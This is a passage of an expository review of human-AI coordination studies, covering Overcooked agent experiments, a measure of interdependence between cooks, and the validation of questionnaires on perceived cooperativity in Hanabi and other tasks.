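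The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ change at random from one training game to the next, and the agent receives them as input. It learns to favor putting onions in pots when ω₂ is positive and to leave that job to its partner when ω₂ is negative. After training, a person can set the weights to choose how the agent behaves.

In the first experiment, 59 people compared this adjustable agent, with all weights set to zero, to a self-play agent. Each person made ten comparisons, playing one 45-second round with each agent and then saying which they preferred. In four of the five kitchens, people scored higher with the adjustable agent and preferred it. The exception was Forced Coordination, where one cook only hands over supplies and only the other can do the three jobs that the weights affect. The agent was the second cook, so changing the weights in training did little to vary its partner's behavior.

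The second experiment had 116 participants, who earned a bonus for each dish. They played with three versions of the same agent. They could set the controllable version to "encourage", "discourage" or "neutral" for onions and for deliveries. The fixed version displayed settings they could not change, and the hidden version displayed no settings. Participants played three rounds with each version in each of two kitchens. They rated the partner on a 21-step scale after every round, and chose which version to play with for the tenth round in each kitchen.

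A regression estimated how each factor affected the ratings while holding the others constant, including the score.

| Change | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more dish delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |
| Settings visible but fixed, compared with hidden | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings controllable, compared with hidden | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

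Seeing the settings alone made the partner seem more predictable, but people enjoyed the partner significantly more only when they could change the settings. Being able to control the partner added about as much to enjoyment as 1.1 extra dishes (1.39 / 1.23). A similar regression predicts that in every kitchen, most people would choose the controllable version for the final round. That choice is a revealed preference because it affected the bonus.

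Control over the partner's settings also raised participants' expectations. They rated the partner as less effective and less enjoyable when they felt it had not followed its settings, and the drop was larger if they had chosen the settings themselves.

In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other combinations of settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people gave up points for a more predictable partner. That may be true, but after three rounds each participant had tried at most three of the nine combinations, so they could hardly have known which scored best.

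The study was obviously about control, so participants may have guessed that the researchers hoped they would like it, which could have biased their ratings. Holding the score constant is also not the same as giving everyone equal scores, because control can change the score.

### How a good score colors the ratings

When the score is visible, participants can easily use it to judge how well the team did. Rating the partner's predictability is harder because they have to remember what the partner did and what they had expected it to do. Participants who can't remember may rate how well the team did instead, so a good score raises every rating. The regression above is consistent with such a halo effect, since each extra dish came with a higher predictability rating. But a predictable partner also makes it easier to deliver dishes, so predictability could instead have raised the score.

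Having everyone rate the same partner after different results would help. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* comes close with a team version of chess. On each turn, one teammate names a type of piece and the other decides which move to make with it. All 21 participants played with the same program, which imitates human players of intermediate strength. Thirteen won, four lost and four drew.

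On a scale of 0 to 6, the winners rated the team's cohesion at 2.82 on average and the others rated it at 1.94. The researchers used a regression to test whether the outcome predicted the ratings:

rating = a + b × won

where "won" is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or draw. With only this one predictor, b is the difference between the two averages.

| Rating | b (winners minus others) | p |
|---|---|---|
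| Cohesion | 0.88 | 0.025 |
| Alignment | 0.76 | 0.056 |
| Trust | 0.92 | 0.117 |
| Satisfaction | 0.97 | 0.220 |

Winners gave higher ratings on all four measures, but only the difference in cohesion was significant, and it would not remain so after a correction for four tests. With so few players, the results cannot rule out an effect of winning on trust and satisfaction. The estimated effects on both are larger than the one on cohesion, but less precise.

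The gap may reflect how much the teammate actually helped rather than a halo effect. The participants' chess ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, and each faced an opponent of about their own strength, while the teammate always played at 1500. The teammate was therefore far stronger than a beginner's opponent and far weaker than an expert's. Beginners may have won more often because it helped them, and experts may have been right to find it a burden. To isolate the halo effect, researchers would have to randomize the outcome, for example by secretly giving some players a weaker opponent, or show the score to only half the participants.

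### What a preference adds to a large lead in score

If people score a third more with one partner and also prefer it, the preference could simply reflect the score. But it still rules out the possibility that the partner raised the score in ways that put people off, such as by taking over the kitchen or refusing to move aside. In Honor of Kings, players liked the supportive agent better although they won slightly less often with it, so a preference doesn't have to follow the result.

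A preference is more informative when two partners score about the same. Among the rival methods in Yang and colleagues' study, for example, GOAT had a slightly higher average score than GAMMA, but participants rated GOAT lower in all six categories. These differences are all small, and the researchers did not test them.

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case. Its agent, also called CooT, chooses its moves using a record of its last five games with a partner. Thirty-six people played with it and with three rival agents.

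| Partner | Average score | Collaboration | Adaptivity | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful agents | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| MEP (varied training partners) | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| HSP (partners with hidden goals) | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |

The imitation agent and MEP differed by only two points, a tenth of a soup, but participants rated MEP much higher for collaboration. They also rated HSP above the imitation agent, although they scored about 10 points less with HSP. The scores can't explain either result. CooT's ratings are harder to interpret because it came first on everything, and its high score may have raised them.

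A partner's average score also doesn't show how much individual results vary. The standard errors in the burrito study imply that people's scores with a given partner had a standard deviation of 150 to 185 points, which is more than PIP's average lead. If the scores were roughly normal, and each person's scores with the three partners were correlated at between 0 and 0.5, about 55% to 63% of participants would have scored highest with PIP. But 72.7% ranked it first. This suggests some people preferred PIP even though they didn't do best with it, although a share based on 66 people has a margin of error of about 11 points. Yang and colleagues have each person's scores and ranking, so they could count how many people gave first place to a partner they hadn't scored highest with.

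Neither result shows that the pair worked together, because one fast cook can earn most of the points alone.

### Who picks the rivals

In all of these method comparisons, the researchers who invented the new partner also chose and trained its rivals. They have more reason to tune their own agent carefully than to do the same for the others. The tuning can be uneven without any dishonesty, because a method's results depend on many small settings that its inventors usually know best.

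The same baseline can therefore be strong in one paper and weak in another. PACE, the strongest baseline in Biswas and colleagues' study, came last of eight methods in Wang and colleagues' games between programs, behind simple imitation. Strouse and colleagues' population agent did better than self-play, but a similar agent in Carroll and colleagues' study did not, possibly because its population had only three members instead of 32. Strouse and colleagues also trained their model of human play on a third less data per kitchen than Carroll and colleagues had used, so the baseline they beat was slightly different from the original, though they saw no noticeable difference in its performance.

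Some researchers give rival methods a fairer chance. Zhang and colleagues trained four of the five rivals separately in each test kitchen, while CECP had never seen those kitchens, so its lead is more impressive than the scores alone suggest. Yang and colleagues retrained GAMMA and GOAT with the same restricted view as PIP. They also enlarged GAMMA's network to about the size of PIP's, to test whether size explained PIP's success. In games between programs, the larger GAMMA scored 145.8 points, below the original's 163.3, while PIP scored 249.0.

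The comparisons that researchers leave out also matter. Yang and colleagues tested six earlier methods with programs but only two with people. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 130 participants each compared the new agent with one older agent, chosen at random. This kept the sessions short, but nobody compared two older agents with each other, so the study can't show directly whether people would have liked any of them about equally well.

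### One short game in one kitchen

Participants in the burrito study and in Zhang and colleagues' study played one game with each partner. This is a reasonable test of zero-shot coordination, but a first impression is a poor guide to which partner someone would prefer after an hour. A partner with unusual habits may be confusing at first but easy to work with later, and one bad collision can spoil a short game.

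A single game also gives an adaptive partner little time to adapt. CooT's record is empty before its first game with someone, so Wang and colleagues had participants play eight rounds in a row with each partner. Even eight may have been too few, since CooT kept improving for up to about 15 rounds in games with programs. Puzzlingly, participants rated CooT clearly above MEP for collaboration (4.0 compared with 3.4) but only slightly above it for adaptivity (3.1 compared with 2.9), the quality CooT was designed to have. Yet their comments mentioned explicit adaptation nine times for CooT, more often than for any other partner.

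The choice of kitchen can change the result. Strouse and colleagues' agent was the most consistently preferred overall, but people sometimes preferred a rival in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. McDonald and Gonzalez's agent also lost its advantage in Forced Coordination. Without these kitchens, the studies would have shown a clearer advantage for the agents. Zhang and colleagues used only two kitchens with people, and each person saw one of them. Wang and colleagues used only Coordination Ring. Of the four agents in their human study, HSP had the highest average score in that kitchen when the partners were programs, slightly ahead of MEP and CooT. With people, CooT scored highest and HSP lowest. This difference made the human study worth running, but a result that changes so much with the partners could also change in another kitchen.

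Nearly all of this research pairs one person with one agent. *Beyond Partner Diversity* put two people and an agent in the same kitchen, and the researchers believe it was the first Overcooked study to do so. With three cooks, participants may blame the agent for problems the other person caused. The ratings are also less independent, because two people judge the same games.

### Questions that don't match

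It would be useful to combine these studies and find out which method people like best. The questions make this nearly impossible.

| Study | People | Partners per person | How participants judged the partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 5 | Strength of preference between the last two |
| Li and colleagues | 130 | 2 | Ratings of intention, contribution and teamwork, then a ranking for fluency, preference and understanding |
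| McDonald and Gonzalez, first experiment | 59 | 2 | Choice between the last two |
| Yang and colleagues | 66 | 3 | Ratings in six categories, then a ranking |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 6 | Seven ratings |
| Wang and colleagues | 36 | 4 | Ratings of collaboration and adaptivity, and a choice of the best |

The share of people who rank a partner first depends on how many partners they compared and how good the others were. CooT's 50% was twice the chance rate with four partners, and PIP's 72.7% was a little more than twice the chance rate with three. Rankings described in similar words can also measure different things. Yang and colleagues describe their final ranking as one by ease of cooperation in one place and by overall experience in another, but someone might find one partner easier to work with and another more fun.

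Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both included MEP, but comparing CECP and CooT by how far each one beat it would be difficult. The two groups trained their own versions of MEP and asked different questions about it, and their participants played for different lengths of time.

### Why agreement still counts

Despite these problems, the studies in the table had similar results. They include 478 people, recruited through at least two online platforms, and six different training methods. People scored higher with the new agent than with its rivals, with exceptions in some kitchens, and gave more favorable answers about it on most of the published questions. The differences are sometimes large. An unlucky order of play or an oddly worded question might turn a 55% preference into 45%, but it could hardly account for 48 first places out of 66.

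The repeated agreement between scores and preferences also makes it less likely that better training raises scores by making people do the adapting. Carroll and colleagues had seen people learn to stay out of a self-play agent's way. If the newer agents scored well by adapting just as little, some of these studies should have found high scores but annoyed participants. Instead, people said that CECP got in their way less than the agents it was compared with, and that PIP was easier to predict.

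The agreement is weaker evidence about how much better each method is, because the methods' inventors ran all six comparisons, and a new method that people disliked might never have been published. An independent group could address both problems by having the same people play with the published agents, unchanged, in the same kitchens, and hiding the score from half of the players.

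## Whether the partner cooperated at all: measuring interdependence in Overcooked

Two cooks can earn a high score without relying on each other, and the human cook may still feel that they worked together. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, therefore argue that researchers should count how often one player's action makes the other's possible. In a study separate from the one on NestRL, they counted these interactions while people played with four well-known agents. They found very few in a kitchen where each player could cook alone, even when the score was high.

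### The same score with and without teamwork

Pairs of players can earn the same score in Overcooked with different amounts of cooperation. In a kitchen with two pots, each cook might fetch onions, fill one pot and serve the soup, which takes 30 seconds. Together they serve four soups in a minute and earn 80 points, without either relying on the other. Another pair might earn 80 points by having one cook put onions on the counter while the other moves them into the pots. In a third pair, the person might make all four soups while the agent stands in a corner.

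Carroll and colleagues thought a pair had to coordinate well to score highly in their kitchens, so they used the score as a proxy for the ability to coordinate. That is reasonable in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone, but in Counter Circuit a pair can score without passing any onions over the counter.

*CHAOPT*, by Bishop, Burgess and colleagues, had already looked beyond the score in the commercial game Overcooked! 2 by counting each cook's productive actions and contribution to the work. These counts would identify the agent in the corner, but they would not separate the first two pairs as clearly, because cooks who work side by side can contribute as much as cooks who pass onions.

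"Cooperation" also has a narrower meaning here than in some other work. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) uses "coordination" for deciding who does what and in what order, and "cooperation" for putting a common goal before one's own interests. Overcooked players share one score and have no conflicting interests in the game, so by these definitions Biswas and colleagues measure a kind of coordination.

### How to count an interaction

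The method describes each action *a* by three lists of facts:

a = ⟨pre(a), add(a), del(a)⟩

The list pre(a) contains what must be true before action a, add(a) contains what becomes true, and del(a) contains what stops being true. For example, to put an onion on the counter, a cook must be holding an onion and the counter must be empty. Afterwards, "onion on counter" is true and "counter empty" is false. This notation, called STRIPS, comes from 1971 research on automated planning.

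Two actions form an interdependence if one player, the giver, makes true what the other player, the receiver, needs later:

add(giver's action) ⊆ pre(receiver's later action)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Read literally, that condition is too strict, because putting an onion down also frees the giver's hands, and the receiver does not need that. The published algorithm requires only one fact to appear on both sides.

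An interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions:

- It reaches the goal, meaning that the object ends up as part of what the team delivers.
- It does not loop. The giver does not get the object back in the same state, and the receiver has not held it in that state before.

An interaction has up to three stages. A player offers an onion by putting it on the counter, which the researchers call a trigger action. The partner accepts by picking it up. The interaction is complete, or constructive, only if the onion goes into a soup that the team serves and has not gone back and forth on the way.

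Here is an invented round with a participant, Ana, in which the program tracks only objects left on counters.

| Step | Move | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana puts onion A on the counter | Offer |
| 2 | The agent picks up A and puts it in the pot | Accepted |
| 3 | Ana puts onion B on the counter | Offer |
| 4 | The agent picks up B and puts it back on the counter | Accepted, then a new offer |
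| 5 | Ana picks up B and carries it round to the pot | Accepted |
| 6 | Ana puts onion C on the counter | Offer |
| 7 | The agent fetches onion D, fills the pot and later serves the soup | No interaction |

The round has four offers, three of them accepted. Only onion A produces a constructive interdependence. Onion B also ended up in the soup, but Ana got it back unchanged, so both exchanges of B count as non-constructive. Nobody took onion C, so one of Ana's three offers went unused. The measure for this round is 1, but it would have been 0 if time had run out before the agent served the soup.

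### The human study

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students aged 18 to 31 from their university. Five took part in a pilot and the other 31 in the final study. Of the 36, 23 had no experience with Overcooked. The four agents were fictitious co-play (FCP), MEP, HSP and Li and colleagues' COLE. All had trained with varied artificial partners, mainly to maximize the team score.

After a practice round with a scripted partner, participants played 16 one-minute rounds in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. According to the study, every round had a different partner, so there were presumably several trained copies of each agent. One passage in the paper describes the task as delivering three soups and another as delivering one, although the best teams scored 120 points, which is six soups.

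After each round, participants rated six statements on a five-point scale. Two were about whether the partners had worked together to deliver the soups and whether the agent had contributed. Two were about whether the participant had tried to work with the agent and whether "my partner responded to my attempts to work with them". The last two were about whether the agent had tried to work with the participant and whether the participant had responded.

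The table gives average results from the version Biswas and colleagues published in 2026. The "per soup" column divides the number of constructive interactions by the number of soups, with each soup worth 20 points. The last column gives the share of participants' offers that the agent did not take up.

| Kitchen | Agent | Score | Constructive interactions | Per soup | Offers not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
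| Counter Circuit | COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 70% |
| | MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 82% |
| | HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 81% |
| | FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 98% |
| Forced Coordination | COLE | 56.9 | 11.4 | 4.0 | 38% |
| | MEP | 44.1 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 40% |
| | HSP | 60.6 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 41% |
| | FCP | 35.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 37% |

A pair that passed every onion in Counter Circuit would have at least three constructive interactions per soup, so none of these teams came close to that rate. Some details are uncertain. For example, COLE's teams averaged 3.29 non-constructive interactions in Counter Circuit in the 2025 version, but 6.29 in the 2026 version.

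### Which measures agreed

In Forced Coordination, score and interdependence had a correlation of 0.81. The kitchen's layout nearly guarantees a strong correlation, because three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup. That makes four interactions per soup, and the average count is almost exactly the score divided by five. If that ratio held in every round, the correlation would be 1, so 0.81 is surprisingly low.

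In Counter Circuit the correlation was only 0.19, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in interactions. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a poor guide to cooperation when cooperation is optional. The agents' averages are less clear. COLE came first on both measures, and the correlation across the averages is about 0.79. With only four agents, though, a correlation that high would arise by chance about one time in five.

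Games between programs show more clearly that a team's score can differ from how much its members interact. Paired with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE had 10.2 constructive interactions and HSP had 1.8. Paired with programs that imitate people, HSP and MEP had the highest scores (160 and 140) and the fewest constructive interactions (4.5 and 1.1). COLE and FCP each scored 100, with 7.5 and 6.0 interactions.

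In Counter Circuit, participants gave an average of 3.33 for whether the partner had responded to their attempts and 3.31 for whether it had tried to work with them, both significantly above the neutral 3 (p = 0.003 and 0.006). Yet the agents had left most of the participants' offers on the counter. Biswas and colleagues take this as evidence that a participant feeling helped does not show that the team used a cooperative strategy.

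Individual ratings varied widely around the averages. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on a scale whose ends are only four points apart, so many participants must have said that the agent did not respond. The tests also treated the 169 ratings as independent, although each person gave several. If the ratings came from 24 people, and ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the p-value for responsiveness would rise from 0.003 to about 0.05.

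Ratings and interdependence did agree in one respect. The 24 people in the comparison between kitchens rated their partners as more responsive in Forced Coordination than in Counter Circuit (p = 0.035), and the agents did accept more offers there, so participants apparently noticed some of the difference.

The study does not report ratings for each agent, so it cannot show whether participants noticed differences between them. It also reports no correlation between ratings and interaction counts, although it has both for the same rounds. That correlation would be the most direct test of whether people's impressions reflect what happened in the game.

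### When is an onion an offer?

The program counts an onion on the counter as an offer whatever the participant intended, so leaving 70% to 98% of offers unused doesn't necessarily make an agent a bad partner. People also put onions down because the pot is full or because they need their hands for a dish. Nearly 40% of offers went unused even in Forced Coordination, where the team could not make soup without handovers, which gives a rough idea of how common such surplus is.

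Explicit requests avoid this problem. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), a study of all-AI teams, reports the percentage of requests that get a truthful reply separately from the number of tasks the team completes. Overcooked players who cannot talk have no equivalent of a request, so researchers would have to ask them afterwards which onions they had meant for the agent.

Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted cook that only put onions on the counter in Counter Circuit, so there was no doubt that it was trying to pass them. COLE left 89% of the onions and MEP left 76%. HSP and FCP accepted none, and their teams scored zero. This is better evidence that the agents could not adapt to a partner trying to pass onions. For HSP and FCP, the failure would have been clear from the score alone.

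When FCP played with people, it accepted fewer than 2% of their offers, but the pairs still averaged about one constructive interaction per round. In most of these interactions, the participant was probably using something the agent had put down. If so, the person did most of the adapting, which the total count does not show. The program records who gave and who received, so the researchers could have reported each direction separately.

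### Dividing the work can be good teamwork

A low interaction count is a fault only if more interactions would have helped the team. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) say that good kitchen partners work in parallel when each can finish a task alone, share a task when that is faster or necessary, and keep out of each other's way. When two cooks make a salad, for example, one should chop the tomato while the other chops the lettuce, since passing the tomato back and forth would slow them down.

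Their experiments with programs also show that a good partner has to recognize when to divide tasks and when to share them. An agent that could do either finished 98% of its tasks, in 35 steps on average. One that always divided them finished 61%, in 72 steps on average, although any kitchen that requires sharing will put such an agent at a disadvantage.

Biswas and colleagues do not show that their participants would have scored more by passing onions. They calculate how many interactions the passing strategy would produce, but not how many points it would earn. Their own training experiment suggests that the gain may be small. They added a reward for constructive interactions:

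new reward = task reward + 0.3 × teaming reward

Agents trained this way had more constructive interactions than before, but their task scores stayed about the same. The extra interactions therefore did not help them make more soup, though the researchers present the result as good news because the agents became more cooperative without scoring much lower. No participants played with these agents, so it is unknown whether people would prefer them.

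A better defense of the measure is that a participant who keeps offering onions to an agent that ignores them has to abandon the plan, and may trust the agent less even if the pair scores well. On this view, the agent should accept handovers when its partner wants them, but working separately is fine if both players prefer it.

The count also leaves out help that doesn't involve an object. An agent that steps back to let a person through a narrow passage may save them several seconds but add nothing to the count. Researchers could include this help by adding facts such as "passage clear" to the notation. The choice of facts also affects which parts of ordinary cooking count. When one cook adds the last onion and the partner serves the soup, this counts as an interaction if the list of facts includes "soup ready", but not if it covers only objects on counters.

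The rule against loops can also exclude useful help. Biswas and colleagues discuss an imagined rescue game in which a nurse frees up space by leaving a medical kit with a teammate, then takes it back and treats a victim. The exchange helped, but the rule excludes it as a loop unless the researchers add a label for temporary transfers.

The counts would be easier to interpret if the study had included pairs of people. Carroll and colleagues describe passing onions in Counter Circuit as a "non-obvious" strategy, so two newcomers might also do it rarely. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, and Biswas and colleagues' software is public, so this comparison may not require new participants.

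More kitchens would help too, since Forced Coordination makes interaction unavoidable and Counter Circuit makes it optional. *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to find environments that bring out different kinds of coordination. Researchers could use such a method to find kitchens where passing is optional but clearly faster.

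### Using score, ratings and interactions together

The three measures are most useful when they disagree. Suppose a team in Counter Circuit scores well with few interactions, as COLE's teams did. If the participant says the agent responded well, the two probably divided the work in a way that suited them. If the participant says the agent did not respond, the participant may have tried to pass onions and given up. The number of unused offers would help confirm this. Counting each cook's soups would show whether the participant did most of the work.

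A low score with many interactions suggests a different problem. The agent may accept every onion but take too long to cook it, or the partners may pass each other things that they could carry faster themselves. A developer could not tell from a rating alone which of these to fix.

In Forced Coordination, the interaction count adds little because it is almost a copy of the score, so the ratings are more informative there.

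Like the comparison of promises with orders in Diplomacy, the interaction count is based on what players did, so it does not depend on their memory. But it includes only the interactions the researchers chose to track. If participants rate an agent as responsive and the count is near zero, the participants may be mistaken, or the agent may have helped in a way the program did not record. Watching a few of those rounds would often show which.

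## Building and checking a questionnaire

Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study rated their AI partners as responsive, although the partners had left most of the offered onions on the counter. The statement about responsiveness may have measured something else, such as how well the round had gone. Researchers can't rule this out just by writing a few plausible statements and averaging the answers. They first have to check whether the answers are consistent and whether they reflect the intended quality.

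### Reliability and validity

Reliability is consistency. One kind is agreement among the items: if several statements all measure trust, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the others. The usual statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha. For items whose answers vary by about the same amount, it is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of items. Three items with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.75, and fourteen items with the same average have an alpha of 0.93. A long questionnaire can therefore have a high alpha even if its items agree only moderately. Researchers usually call 0.7 acceptable and 0.9 excellent.

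The other kind is agreement between repeated ratings. Suppose five people rate a partner 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A week later, they watch recordings of the same games and rate it 3, 2, 4, 6 and 5. The correlation between the two sets is 0.8. If all five had instead rated the partner one point lower the second time, the correlation would be 1, because shifting every rating by the same amount doesn't change a correlation.

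A questionnaire is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose 100 people play with identical copies of an agent and rate how cooperative it was, and the researchers secretly give half of them easier games. The items have an alpha of 0.93, but the average rating is 4.8 in the easier games and 3.6 in the others. If the agent behaved the same way in both, the questionnaire is reliable but partly measures how well the game went.

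Researchers can rarely test validity so directly. More often, they compare a new scale with existing ones and check that it correlates most with those closest in meaning. As with the Hanabi team scores, random error lowers the correlation, and here both measures contain some:

observed r = true r × √(α₁ × α₂)

where α₁ and α₂ are the reliabilities of the two scales.

### Two scales for cooperation

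In April 2026, researchers at Honda Research Institute Europe and the University of Lübeck published two questionnaires in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. Each has one version for AI partners and one for human partners, which differ only in whether they refer to "the agent" or "the person".

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers the partner's behavior during one stretch of joint work. The researchers started from a published list of eight things a good partner does, such as making its intentions visible, knowing its own limits and accepting direction. They turned the list into 15 statements in everyday language. Each statement begins with "I had the feeling that" and continues with, for example, "the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve". People answer on a six-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree".

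The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether participants felt that they and the agent were a team. The researchers expect this feeling to grow as partners work together repeatedly. The scale draws on evolutionary theories in which cooperating means giving something up to help someone else, so it covers what both the participant and the agent contribute. Three of its nine items are about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), three are about the participant ("I supported the agent"), and three are about the agent ("The agent supported me").

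The 409 people who tested the scales came from three studies. In one, 94 students played Hanabi. In another, 182 people checked encyclopedia articles for errors with four versions of a chatbot. One version simplified the text without being asked, and another failed to help with the task. In the third study, 133 drivers rated Tesla's route and charging planner. The drivers answered only the cooperativity items, because the researchers considered the planner a tool that could hardly be a teammate.

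### Ninety-four people play Hanabi

Each student played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. They played with the person in one session and with both agents in another. The 94 students, 74 of them women, had an average age of 23 and received course credit.

Piers follows rules derived from human play, while Rainbow learned the game by playing only with Piers. The researchers therefore predicted that participants would rate the human highest and Rainbow lowest.

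After two games with a partner, participants learned whether it had been a person or an artificial agent, and then filled in the questionnaires. The table gives the average ratings for the scales and three individual items. The last column shows the range of alpha across the three kinds of partner.

| Scale or item | Human | Piers | Rainbow | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Cooperativity Scale | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 0.92–0.95 |
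| Teaming: team items | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Teaming: partner items | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 0.69–0.80 |
| Teaming: self items | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.37–0.50 |
| Partner was predictable | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 | – |
| Partner could detect difficulties | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 | – |
| Partner put aside its own goals | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 | – |

The prediction held for cooperativity. Rainbow scored more than a standard deviation below each of the other partners, while the human scored slightly higher than Piers (d = 0.23, p = 0.021). On the full teaming scale, the difference between the human and Piers was not quite significant.

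This was an easy test, however, because the researchers chose Rainbow expecting it to be a poor partner. A single question about which partner people preferred would probably have identified it too, as one did for the learned agent in Siu and colleagues' first Hanabi study. The individual items are more informative. For example, participants found Piers exactly as predictable as a person but much less able to notice difficulties, which a developer could use. The researchers recommend reading the items this way to find out which abilities an agent seems to lack.

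### Do the items belong together?

The researchers used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying qualities that would explain why answers to different items rise and fall together. For the cooperativity items, one quality was enough, and it accounted for 47% to 55% of the variation in the Hanabi answers.

One item, about whether the partner could tell that the two players were approaching the task differently, fitted the scale badly. Its correlation with the other items was only about 0.3 for the human and for Piers. Participants had also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, and they were least confident about this item. The researchers dropped it, leaving 14 items. A model with a single underlying quality then fitted most of the eight sets of ratings reasonably well, but fitted poorly for the chatbot that added sources to its corrections.

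This result partly conflicts with the advice to read items separately. If one general impression explains about half of the variation, much of any single answer reflects that impression, and some of the rest is random error. With 94 people, a gap of 0.8 points on one item, like the one for detecting difficulties, is probably real, but smaller gaps could easily mislead a developer.

The researchers had planned three groups of items for the teaming scale (team, self and partner), but the Hanabi answers did not fall into those groups. The team items grouped with two of the partner items, and the two items about putting one's own goals aside formed a separate group. The researchers kept the planned grouping because it fitted the chatbot ratings better.

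The self items were the weakest. With Rainbow, their alpha of 0.37 implies an average correlation of only about 0.16 between items. Participants gave themselves about 4.6 whichever partner they had. The researchers suggest that people like to think of themselves as cooperative, and that Hanabi gives them no way to be uncooperative. Including these items makes the full teaming scale less sensitive to differences between partners. Rainbow scored lower than the human partner by 1.9 points on the team items and 2.0 on the partner items, but by only 1.2 on the full scale. The researchers advise reporting the three parts separately.

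The item about the partner putting aside its own goals had no sensible answer, because Hanabi partners have the same goal. Participants were less confident about this answer than about any other on the teaming scale, but they still gave the human 3.7, Piers 3.1 and Rainbow 2.2, the same order as on the cooperativity scale. When people can't answer a question sensibly, they apparently fall back on their general opinion of the partner. This halo effect makes the items agree more, so a high alpha can't reveal it.

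### Cooperative or just competent?

To test validity, the researchers compared the cooperativity scale with six existing measures. They predicted strong correlations with competence, transparency and trustworthiness, and weaker ones with acceptance, warmth and usefulness. The average correlations followed this pattern, at 0.74, 0.68 and 0.66 for the first three and 0.64, 0.57 and 0.53 for the others.

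The differences are small, and the averages come from different groups of people. Only the Tesla drivers rated both trustworthiness and acceptance, and for them the order was reversed, with correlations of 0.57 for trustworthiness and 0.64 for acceptance. The usefulness questions had an alpha of only about 0.7. Correcting for this with the formula above raises their correlation with cooperativity from 0.53 to about 0.65, so the two may be closer in meaning than they appear.

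When students rated their human partner in Hanabi, their ratings of cooperativity and competence had a correlation of 0.84. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is between about 0.88 and 0.96, depending on how reliable the competence ratings were. At that level, the two questionnaires are close to measuring the same thing.

This may be specific to Hanabi, where a partner who plays badly can't help much. A better test would be a game in which a partner can be skilled without being helpful. In the Coins experiments by McKee and colleagues, people rated selfish agents as more competent than prosocial ones but liked them less. If the new scale measures cooperation, the prosocial agents should score higher on it than the selfish ones.

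Participants also filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting, so a passing mood could have raised or lowered all their answers. The researchers list this as a limitation and recommend spreading the questionnaires over time. They have not yet compared the scales with team scores, errors or other game records. The scales measure participants' impressions reliably, but how those impressions relate to the partner's behavior is largely untested.

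### What telling people about the partner can change

Revealing the partner's identity only after the games kept prejudice from affecting how people played, especially with the first partner. After participants learned what that partner was, they may have started guessing about the next one, just as Cicero's opponents in Diplomacy tried to work out who was a machine.

The ratings had no such protection. A student who has just learned that the partner was a program may reinterpret an odd move as a malfunction, or a clever one as luck. The human's 0.4-point lead over Piers could come from better play, from the label, or from both. The label is less likely to explain the 1.3-point gap between Piers and Rainbow, because participants knew that both were artificial.

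Because the questionnaire refers to either "the person" or "the agent", it is hard to avoid revealing which one the partner was before participants give their ratings. If it used a neutral phrase such as "my partner", half of the participants could give their ratings before learning this and half afterwards. The difference between the two groups' ratings would show how much the label affects them.

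Experiments that change only the label give mixed results. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, 236 people played a game about sharing money in groups of three humans and one program, which was labeled on screen as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so the group gained if everyone contributed, but each player did better by keeping their own tokens.

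People contributed an average of 0.4 fewer tokens when the label was "AI", with a 90% interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. The researchers had set 5 tokens as the smallest difference that would matter, but had not preregistered this limit. The whole interval is within 5 tokens of zero, so they conclude that the two labels were practically equivalent. Ratings of the group's trustworthiness, fairness and cohesion did not differ significantly either. About 19% of participants doubted the description of their group, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

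The calculation treated participants as independent, although they played in groups of three and reacted to the same totals. If the average contributions of people in the same group had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would still fit within 5 tokens, but at a correlation of 0.5 it would extend just beyond 5.

More importantly, players saw only the group's total and never what the fourth player had contributed. They contributed about as much with a program that gave all its tokens as with one that gave none, so it isn't surprising that a label made no detectable difference either.

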